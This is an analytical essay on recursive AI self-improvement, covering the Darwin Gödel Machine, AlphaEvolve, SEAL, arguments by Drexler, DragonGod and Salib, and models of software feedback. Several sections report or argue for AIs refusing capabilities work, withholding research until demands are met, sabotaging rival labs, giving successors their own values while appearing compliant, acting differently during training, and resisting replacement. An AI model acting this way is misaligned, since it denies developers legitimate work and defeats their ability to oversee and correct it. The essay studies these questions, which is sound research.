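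DragonGod admitted that this rested on intuitions about language models, and that the objection would fail if someone automated the design of intelligent systems. The argument is also incomplete, because understanding a network is only one way to improve it. Training routinely improves networks without anyone understanding them.

### Source code and compiled code

One reader replied that the weights are like compiled code, which hardly anyone reads. Someone who wants a better program edits the readable source code and compiles it again. On this view, the source code of a deep learning system consists of

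- the code that defines the architecture;
- the code that collects and prepares the data;
- the training code;
- the software that surrounds the finished network and puts it to use.

All of this is ordinary text of the kind language models edit every day. DragonGod replied to the reader that such edits would not gain much, but this doesn't imply that they are impossible.

The reply refutes the claim that there is nothing to edit, but the comparison with a compiler leaves out how slow and unpredictable training is. Compiling usually takes seconds or minutes, and a competent programmer can often predict what an edit will do. Training a large model can take months, and nobody can predict from the training code which problems the model will solve. A model can therefore change its source code easily, but only a trial can show whether the change improved anything. How useful each part is for self-improvement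 depends largely on how much time and compute a trial takes and how far one can trust the result.

### The surrounding software

Trials of changes to the software around the model take the fewest resources. A language model only produces text. For longer jobs, developers put it inside a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that contains its instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to stop. The model and this program together make an agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call an agent's changes to its own harness the most concrete form of an AI rewriting itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as a faster improvement loop than changing the model, because it requires no training. A trial means running the modified agent on some test tasks.

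For *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that improves in this way. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

The system starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent's underlying language model is frozen, meaning its weights never change. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent first attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still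 edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. The archive keeps every agent that still works, including mediocre ones, because a later improvement may build on them.

On the main benchmark, SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix problems in real software projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from fairly mundane changes, such as letting agents view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, replace a specific piece of text, and make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the original run, the starting agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

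Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which only the original agent made modifications. It progressed at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that the improved agents were better than the original at making further improvements. The whole run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, which is slow for a seed AI but much faster than training a new large model.

The agent rewrote its tools and working methods, but not its underlying model. It also could not change the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. Zhang and colleagues envisioned agents that would rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but left this to future work because of the computation it would need.

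### Code that makes training cheaper

AI can also speed up the programs that train and run it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to improve programs. A model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new version, and a database stores good versions as starting points for further changes.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a low-level routine that multiplies large matrices on the chips that train Gemini. The chips split each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the block size. A rule's score was the time the kernel took on real chips. Because the rule did not alter the arithmetic, a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong. Engineers gave AlphaEvolve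 half of the matrix shapes they had collected from real use and kept the other half for testing.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any improvement to it could have saved. Google DeepMind also reports that such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and it removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future chip, a saving that other design tools found independently.

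Here a model did contribute to the training of its successors. AlphaEvolve made training more efficient, but it did not change Gemini's existing weights or improve what the model learned. The saved compute could be used for more training, which might produce a more capable model, though this feedback takes months.

### Training data

A model can change its own weights without understanding them by choosing what to learn from. *Self-Adapting Language Models* describes a method called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training examples and can also choose some of the training settings. Trying out a set of examples and settings requires a short round of further training, which takes more compute than testing a new tool but far less than training a model from scratch.

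In one experiment in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads a passage and writes training data based on it. The training program updates the model's weights using these data, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop rewards the model for writing data that lead to better answers, so over many passages it gets better at writing them. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage itself, and 47.0% after training on data it wrote after the outer loop had trained it. Its data also worked better than data from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

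SEAL is the clearest of these examples of a model that changes its own weights and gets better at choosing the changes, but its freedom is narrow. In both SEAL and a follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model chooses only data and settings. People fix the rule that turns these into new weights and supply the tasks that determine whether an edit earns a reward. The follow-up notes that a "self-edit" could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rebuilds the software around the model.

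### Architecture and training methods

The deepest edits to the source code change the network's architecture, the formula that measures its errors, or the method that adjusts its weights. A better design can benefit every model that developers train afterwards, but testing it fully requires training a new network. One reader of DragonGod's post imagined an AI that proposes complete designs and learns from their scores, and guessed that this search would need several thousand training runs. At the reader's estimate of more than $2 million per run, 3,000 runs would cost more than $6 billion.

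Researchers avoid most of this cost by testing ideas on small networks. These tests take little compute, and researchers can judge the results by measuring how well each network predicts text it has not seen. But an idea that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, so someone eventually has to run a large trial.

AlphaEvolve has shown on a small scale that language models can make edits of this sort. In one task, it edited a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. The program adjusts numbers by the same general method as neural network training, and AlphaEvolve changed the adjustment method, the starting values and the error formula over 15 modifications. With programs like this, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method that covered this case had needed 49. This is evidence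 that AI has the relevant skill, but it isn't self-improvement, because the program AlphaEvolve improved was not a language model.

### Editing the weights directly

A model could also edit its weights instead of the source code. In a sense, training already edits the weights. To improve on training, an AI using another method would have to find changes that training misses, or find the same changes with less computation.

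In the discussion of the 2023 post, one reader suggested that AI could learn to predict the effects of such edits, as it had learned to predict how proteins fold. DragonGod doubted that anyone could tell which way to move the weights without running the network on examples and measuring its errors. The reader replied that predicting a protein's shape without simulating the physics had also seemed fanciful. Another participant thought direct editing was possible but would probably continue to take more resources than further training to produce a given behaviour.

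Making an edit takes almost no effort, but checking it is harder because the same weights contribute to many abilities, and a change that helps with one may damage another. People have made some crude edits, such as redirecting a small maze-solving network by adding a vector to its internal activity. They also routinely reduce the computing resources networks need by storing each weight with fewer digits or deleting the weights that matter least. An AI could do these things too, but they require little insight into how the network works. No model in the demonstrations above found and repaired a flaw in its own weights, so DragonGod's argument still holds for this kind of self-improvement.

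| System | What it changed | Did it change the model's weights? | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and working methods | No | The model and the procedure for choosing parents |
| AlphaEvolve | Code for training, scheduling and chips | No, but it made training later models cheaper | The evaluators |
| SEAL | Training data and settings | Yes | The update rule and the tasks |

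### Better systems and better improvers

By 2026 there were many more systems like these, but few of their developers had shown that the process was recursive. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 60% of the studies, researchers tested the result on tasks they had not used to select the changes. In only 22%, they tested at least two complete reruns of the process, which would help to rule out a lucky run.

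A system can improve itself many times without getting better at making improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test to tell the two apart. For a coding agent, this would mean giving the original and final versions the same third agent to improve, with the same budget, and comparing the results. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with equal budgets. The other claims may still be true. Zhang and colleagues' claim is supported by a comparison with a version whose modifier stays fixed, but as the run goes on, the two versions are also modifying different agents, so the comparison does not isolate the modifier's contribution.

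The loop can also seem to be improving the system when it isn't. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an experiment in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, but its accuracy on a hidden test did not improve. In another experiment, a robot's new skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never managed the task they were meant for.

Chen, Wang and Qu find that self-improvement works best where the check is strongest. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's unaided opinion of its own work lowest. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly reports that more than two thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed rely on a target that a machine can check. Making a kernel faster is an ideal target because the gain can be timed. It is much harder to check automatically whether a research question is worth pursuing.

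The published studies may lag behind what the leading companies can do. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish, and that this hides the most advanced work in particular.

### A system, its successor and its laboratory

People use "self-improvement" for at least three processes. A system can rewrite itself, as SEAL does when it changes its weights. An AI can build a successor, which starts with new weights and may have a different architecture. Or a research organisation can improve its AI while AI systems do a growing share of the organisation's work.

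The boundaries are not sharp. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a copy of an agent and keeps the original, so one could describe each round as rewriting or as building a successor. But the differences affect which abilities the AI needs. An AI that rewrites its own mind directly needs some way to find useful changes in its existing weights. An AI that builds a successor needs to be good at AI research, but it can let training set the weights. It also faces the question of whether the successor will share its goals. In an automated research organisation, no single AI has to do the whole job. One model can write kernels while another prepares data and people decide what to train.

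DragonGod accepted that AI might design better training methods and architectures, and called this the closest deep learning comes to the seed AI idea, but classed it as building successors. DragonGod agreed that a series of successors could still produce a sudden takeoff, but thought this seemed unlikely because of the cost of training.

### Drexler's direct route

Four years earlier, Drexler (2019) had argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that an intelligence explosion does not need an AI that transforms itself. AI research consists of many tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. Because these tasks are only loosely connected and none requires an AI that can do everything, developers can automate them separately and in almost any order. As they automate more tasks, advances in AI speed up the work that leads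 to further advances. Drexler cited several 2017 projects in which AI had already automated parts of this work.

Drexler concluded that self-transforming agents "have no natural role" in automated AI research, which might produce such an agent but would not need one. He argued that having one system improve itself is no simpler than coordinating many, because drawing a boundary around a system does not simplify what is inside. The agent would need all the abilities that AI research requires, and would also have to combine them tightly and act on its own. That makes it harder to build than an automated research process made of separate parts, so it should arrive later.

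Drexler also thought that central development would usually give better results. A company that makes self-driving cars can train a better driving system on the experience of its whole fleet, which amounts to millions of miles a day, while a car that modified itself would have only its own experience. The company can also test one version thoroughly before installing it in every car, which would be difficult if each car kept modifying itself.

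This is a strong argument that self-rewriting is unnecessary, and AI development since then mostly supports it. AlphaEvolve helped improve Gemini's training without any model having to inspect its own workings. But Drexler also expected general-purpose agents to have no natural place in AI research, and he underestimated their role. According to a figure that Chen, Wang and Qu cite, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Such an agent can do much of the work on later models without changing its own weights, so the part of Drexler's argument about self-transformation still holds.

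The argument does not establish that an explosion will happen. Drexler reasoned that if machines can do any given human task, they can eventually do all the tasks of AI research. Even if so, a few tasks could remain hard to automate for a long time and hold back the rest. He and DragonGod agreed that AI does not need to rewrite its own mind to become dangerous or transformative, but they disagreed about the slower-looking alternative. DragonGod thought the expense of training would restrain it, whereas Drexler saw no obvious limit to its pace and thought people could readily control it.

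### Does a laboratory have a "self"?

If a company's staff and its AI systems jointly build a better model, it is unclear what has improved itself. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) notes that people now use "recursive self-improvement" for the prospect of language models accelerating AI progress on their own. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's 2008 description, in which someone gives an AI the task "redesign your own cognitive algorithms".

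Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He cites a remark by Chen, Wang and Qu that every improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgment. He infers that an AI improves only as far as somebody has found a good automatic replacement for a particular judgment. Developers have good replacements in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and they train models heavily on such problems. He argues that progress there does not show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to drive their own improvement.

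He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Agents running the same trained model tend to make similar choices, so without variety from outside, their work may converge instead of improving. As evidence, he describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they did badly at the research itself and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

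The study is good evidence that the agents it tested could not yet do open-ended research alone. The microphone comparison is a less convincing objection to an automated laboratory, because a laboratory gets information from outside the loop. It can measure how long a program takes to run on a chip, its experiments can produce unexpected results, and users find mistakes. But Salvaggio's concern about variety is well founded. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when Zhang and colleagues removed its archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version. The result also shows that keeping an archive is one way to maintain variety.

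He is also right that the word "self" can hide a lot of human work. If people choose the research questions and AI runs the experiments, the organisation is improving its AI, and calling this self-improvement makes the AI sound more independent than it is. But the word matters less than whether better AI makes the organisation better at producing the next AI. Suppose a laboratory repeated a year's work with the same staff, chips and budget, but with the previous year's models instead of its current ones. If the resulting successor were worse or took longer to build, that would show that the newer models had made the laboratory better at improving AI. This would be recursive improvement even if no model had changed any of its own weights.

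## Whether an AI would choose to build a stronger successor

An AI that can build a better AI might still have no reason to. Early accounts of AI risk mostly assumed it would have one, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. A more capable AI would be better at running a factory, trading shares or looking for proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares still hold this view. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will".

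Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts most of the reasoning behind this but draws the opposite conclusion. If a much more capable AI would endanger the people who built it, he argues, it would likewise endanger a less capable AI that built it. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that AIs act as if they had goals.

### Why a successor could threaten its maker

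The standard case for danger has three premises, none of which depends on the maker being human. The first is that alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard. The second is that a highly capable AI could have any goal, good or bad. The third is that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with nearly every goal, so capable AIs tend to adopt them. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and destroys its maker when the maker tries to stop it.

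A seed AI seemed to have a way around this. Its readable code would include its goal, so it could rewrite its memory or search methods without changing that goal. It would also have a reason to preserve the goal. An idealised agent that judges every plan by its present goals and can foresee the results will avoid changing those goals, because a successor with different ones would achieve less of what the agent is aiming for.

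Even such an agent would have difficulty trusting a successor. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on what they can prove within some mathematical system. Before building a successor that uses the same system, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself in general, so the agent can trust only successors that use weaker systems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites this work and treats it as an open question how goals would persist when systems based on language models revise themselves many times.

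An AI built with deep learning has the same reason to preserve its goals but no easy way to do so. The goal that people write down is a scoring formula for training, and the network may learn a different goal that tends to go with a high score. Salib cites an experiment with an AI that earned rewards for opening locked chests in a simulated world, using one key per chest. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

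Suppose that an AI has learned to value bending metal into paper clips, because bending earned it high scores. It uses the same scoring formula to train a successor, which discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor scores higher, but it doesn't pursue the first AI's goal. The first AI couldn't copy that goal into the successor, because training has scattered it across billions of weights that the AI can't interpret. It would run the same risk if it retrained itself. Backups might not help, since an AI whose goals had changed would have a reason to keep the new ones.

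Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people. This may overstate the difficulty. A reader of David Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* pointed out that the method that produced the AI is already available, and that running it again will probably produce something similar. An AI could also write the successor's training data. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that learned changes can reach successor models through generated data. This is a danger for people, but it might also let an AI pass on goals that it can't read. It is unclear how reliably this would work if the successor were much more capable.

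### Which ability comes first

The danger restrains an AI only if the AI can recognise it and cannot yet remove it. Salib therefore considers the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's initial estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
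| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Holds back until it can align | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Holds back until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He considers "risk, improvement, alignment" by far the most likely order. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs both that understanding and skill in advanced AI research. Alignment appears harder still, because most ways of making AI more capable do not align it. Human experience fits this ranking, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

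Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* is a forum post that makes much the same argument but goes further, claiming that a fast takeoff by misaligned AI is impossible unless people build a misaligned AI that can solve alignment.

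Salib is not very worried about the orders in which alignment comes before improvement, because they would be likely only if aligning AI were easier than improving it. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should solve alignment soon. But this argument assumes that people and AIs face equally hard alignment problems. If an AI can pass on its own goals more easily than people can instil theirs, it could improve itself freely while people still had no way to align it.

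### When the gamble is worth taking

An AI that recognises the danger may still decide to accept it. Let V₀ be how well its goals would fare if it built nothing, and V₁ how well they would fare with a successor that shared them. Suppose that a successor with other goals would be worth nothing to it. If q is the probability that the successor shares its goals, building is the better choice when

q × V₁ > V₀, or equivalently q > V₀ / V₁.

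With the invented values V₀ = 20 and V₁ = 100, the AI should build if q is above 20%. An AI would hold back only if it were already doing fairly well or had little chance of aligning the successor. Most replies to Salib amount to reasons why one of these conditions might not hold.

An AI can raise q without solving alignment in general. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems about as capable as people might start with a successor that is only slightly more capable and can still be trusted. It adds that these systems could do more alignment research in a few months than the whole field has done so far. But errors accumulate even over small steps. If each successor has a 95% chance of keeping the goals, the chance that the goals survive ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Salib's pause could therefore still happen, though it might be short. And if the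 original AI is misaligned, preserving its goals does not make people safer.

Salib's argument applies even to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, as long as it cares whether its goals do. He notes that such an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that fully shared its goals. The argument does fail for an AI with no lasting goals, such as one that only tries to finish its current task. But the usual premise that an AI would want to improve itself fails there too, since this AI would do so only if the task called for it. Current models may be closer to this kind of AI. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that behaviour resembling self-preservation can emerge as a side effect of pursuing a task. None of the three research groups whose experiments it discusses claims that today's models have any stake in their own existence.

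Competition lowers V₀. If a rival's AI is likely to build a dangerous successor anyway, an AI that holds back may lose everything it was trying to protect. With V₀ at 5 instead of 20, it should build at any q above 5%. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate better than people do. The first AIs able to improve themselves would be few, identical copies could predict one another, and AIs could reveal their code to prove their intentions. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. But he concedes that revealing code helps only if the other AIs can understand it. Neural networks are hard to understand, which is also why building a successor is risky.

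Manheim's readers described two tabletop exercises about such choices. In one, the misaligned AIs refused to start an intelligence explosion because they doubted that they could control the resulting superintelligences. In the other, an American AI stopped contributing to capabilities research until the labs met its demands, but was still willing to sabotage China's progress. These games show that people who think about AI risk find refusal plausible, which is weak evidence about what AIs would do. Salib's argument fails when AIs face competition and can't make credible agreements, and nobody knows how often that would happen.

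Some improvements pose little risk to an AI's goals, so q is close to 1. For example, a model would keep its goals if it ran on faster code of the kind AlphaEvolve found. Salib answers that even improvements like these can be risky. Copies of an AI may compete if each values only its own output, and a mind that ran vastly faster might develop different priorities. He adds that people would probably notice an AI building a chip factory. But these risks give an AI little reason to refuse a modest increase in speed or better tools, like those the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote for itself. The argument therefore applies only to changes that could alter an AI's goals, such as training new weights. Safer improvements might also make the AI better at aligning a riskier successor later.

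### When a company gives the order

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI itself decides whether to build a stronger successor. Salib acknowledges that people could make AI superhuman without any AI choosing to improve itself, for instance by running millions of human-level AIs together. He also sets aside narrow tools that people might use to improve AI because they are not self-improving in his sense, though he considers them a serious danger.

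These exceptions have since become normal. According to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), models increasingly generate training data for their successors, evaluate early versions of them and steer their training. A company can assign this work to a model that has no view about its successor's goals.

A model could refuse, and Manheim argues that it should, because models that help build more advanced AI are creating their own replacements rather than improving themselves. He admits that companies could punish refusal or keep trying until they had a model that complied. The threat of replacement may also give a model a reason to cooperate. If the company will replace it either way, helping might at least give it some influence over the successor.

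Training away refusals could be difficult if a model can tell training from real work and behaves differently in each. Still, a company is unlikely to keep using a research model that won't do research. The plateau Salib predicts therefore shouldn't happen as long as companies control their models and want more capable ones. This argument doesn't refute his claim about AIs acting on their own initiative. But an AI that could stop its developers from improving AI would already be dangerously outside their control, whether or not it chose to build a successor.

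### How models have behaved so far

The closest experiments involve instructions, small training jobs or hypothetical choices, not a real opportunity to train a more capable successor. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, could test its drafts in conversations, and could stop when it judged that no more changes were needed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all nine of their runs. GPT-4o did so in one of nine, and Stroganov let another of its runs continue for 101 rounds.

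Claude Opus 4.5 described making further changes without evidence of a problem as "dishonest", so it doesn't seem to have stopped to avoid losing its goals. All six models kept writing values such as honesty and curiosity into their prompts, even after more than 100 changes. This is limited evidence that goals persist, because the weights never changed and Stroganov measured the text of the prompts, not the models' subsequent behavior.

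In 2026 the organisers of AI Village, a project in which AI agents from several companies work together for days at a time, asked the agents to fine-tune a model to lead them. *AIs finetune their own leader a barking simpleton* describes the result. The agents first chose a model too small to do the job and began with 35 training examples. They moved to a more capable model only when the organisers told them to. They focused on speed and cost and showed little concern about what their leader might do. This was a single run. The final leader was also based on the same model as one of the agents, so the agents had less reason for caution than an AI building something far more capable.

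Other researchers have tested whether a model would make its successor loyal to itself. In one question from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the misaligned answer is to give the successor the model's own values while making it appear to follow the official specification. Hao and Ho offered five models a similar choice without the deception, asking them to imagine that they had built a much more capable successor and had to decide how to configure it. In 96% of answers, the models chose a successor that would follow the human operator. The options did not include refusing to build the successor, so the result does not show whether the models would have refused.

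Hao and Ho then trained versions of the models to give a particular account of what "I" refers to, using examples that contained no wishes or value judgments. Versions trained to identify with their model family, their goal or their preferences chose the operator only 41% to 46% of the time, and made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. Versions trained to identify with their exact weights or their running process, which a successor could not carry on, still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

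In another scenario, the models had to approve or reject their own replacement. Versions that identified with their preferences approved an identical replacement in 84% of answers and an unrelated one in 13%. The untrained models approved the identical replacement in 47% of answers and the unrelated one in 58%. The first result is roughly what Salib's argument predicts for an AI that has something to preserve, but the questions were hypothetical, and the pattern appeared only after training.

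## How diminishing returns, compute and training time limit the feedback loop

An AI that is able and willing to build a better successor may still gain little by doing so. DragonGod raised this as a separate objection in the 2023 post, arguing that even if an AI could rewrite its own mind, the gains would be less radical than people had imagined, because each further step in intelligence takes more computation than the last.

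### Complexity theory and scaling laws

Computer scientists can prove limits on how quickly some problems can be solved. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing them two at a time needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case. For many other problems, the best known methods take exponentially long. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle a problem only about ten units larger in the same time. DragonGod thought of intelligence as something like problem-solving ability, and so expected it to grow much more slowly than the computing resources behind it, even if the algorithms were redesigned.

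DragonGod saw the same pattern in scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to the measured performance of neural networks as they grow. A language model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, falls as a power of its training compute. Suppose that the power is −0.05:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Halving the loss then takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. A 10% reduction takes about eight times as much. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes nine or ten years.

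DragonGod's argument was about how quickly AI could improve, and DragonGod did not conclude that AI could never far exceed people. If each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, AI can improve quickly only while compute grows even faster, and chips take money and time to make.

One reviewer of the post replied that loss is a poor guide to ability. Loss measures single predictions, whereas research requires getting a long chain of steps right. Suppose a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising per-step accuracy to 99.9%, an improvement that would hardly show up in an average, raises the success rate to 90%.

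The reply is correct but incomplete, because moving from 99% to 99.9% means making a tenth as many mistakes. If mistakes also fell only as compute to the power −0.05, that would take 10²⁰ times as much compute. So the reply works only if errors on the steps that matter fall much faster than average loss, or if agents learn to catch and repair them.

Broader measures of ability don't settle whether returns to compute are diminishing. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, which has risen by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. That looks like diminishing returns if every point is worth the same, but not if each point is worth much more than the one before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives chess as an example. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly,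 but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

DragonGod's mathematical point also concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, so it puts no useful bound on the next few steps. Two programs can both take time proportional to n log n even if one is a hundred times faster. One commenter noted that, over a short stretch, a collection of such one-off gains can help as much as an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Another pointed out that people learn from far less data than neural networks need, so large improvements must be possible under some design. Improvements of this kind have already been large. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

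The theorems therefore do little to rule out a takeoff that goes well beyond human ability and then stops. The rate at which software improvements get harder to find matters more.

### A model of software feedback

Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including architectures, training methods, data and the programs around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

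Which force wins depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Write S for software efficiency and R for all the research effort so far, in suitable units:

S = R^r

Once AI does the research, effort arrives at a rate proportional to S. The rest follows in three steps.

- To double S, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
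- The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much additional effort as the last one.
- But AI now supplies effort twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

Each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before if r = 0.8, and 0.89 times as long if r = 1.2. In the growth equation used earlier for seed AI, the corresponding exponent is p = 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

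| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 57 months | 295 months | None |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months | None |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months | 75 months | 110 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 months | 40 months | 41 months |

Crossing r = 1 changes where the process ends up but does not make it sudden. With r = 1.2, the model goes to infinity only after more than nine years, and for the first few years its growth would be hard to distinguish from a steady exponential.

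The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If that cut the first doubling to one month, every time in the table would be one-twelfth as long. Software would then improve a thousandfold in about six months with r = 1.2, and in about two years with r = 0.8, although in the second case each doubling would take longer than the last.

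### Estimating r

If software efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson estimated efficiency growth from several areas of machine learning and computer science. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the compute needed to run a system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. If that number had doubled every 18 months, say, r would be 18/15 = 1.2. They conclude that efficiency probably grew faster than effort, which would put r above 1, high enough for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware.

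*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates r at about 1, right on the boundary. It assumes that software efficiency, experimental compute and research staff each tripled every year, and it counts both compute and staff as research effort. The paper also lists other estimates of efficiency growth, which lead to very different values of r.

| Estimate of yearly growth in software efficiency | r if research effort triples each year | r if it doubles each year |
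|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training on text, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold (the same, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold (initial training on text) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all of development) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold (all of development) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The paper reports that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, so both columns are defensible if we count only people. The evidence is therefore compatible with both a loop that fades quickly and one that explodes. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, object to such estimates more generally. They find suggestive evidence that returns are high enough to sustain acceleration, but consider it highly uncertain because the data are weak and the models omit important features of AI research.

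One such feature is the difference between small and large models in the table's first two rows. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses, found that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Some improvements may pay off only when there is a lot of compute to use them. An extreme version of this idea sets capability C equal to

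C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until T grows as well. If real progress were anything like this, estimates of r from years when compute was growing rapidly would be too high for a world in which it stood still.

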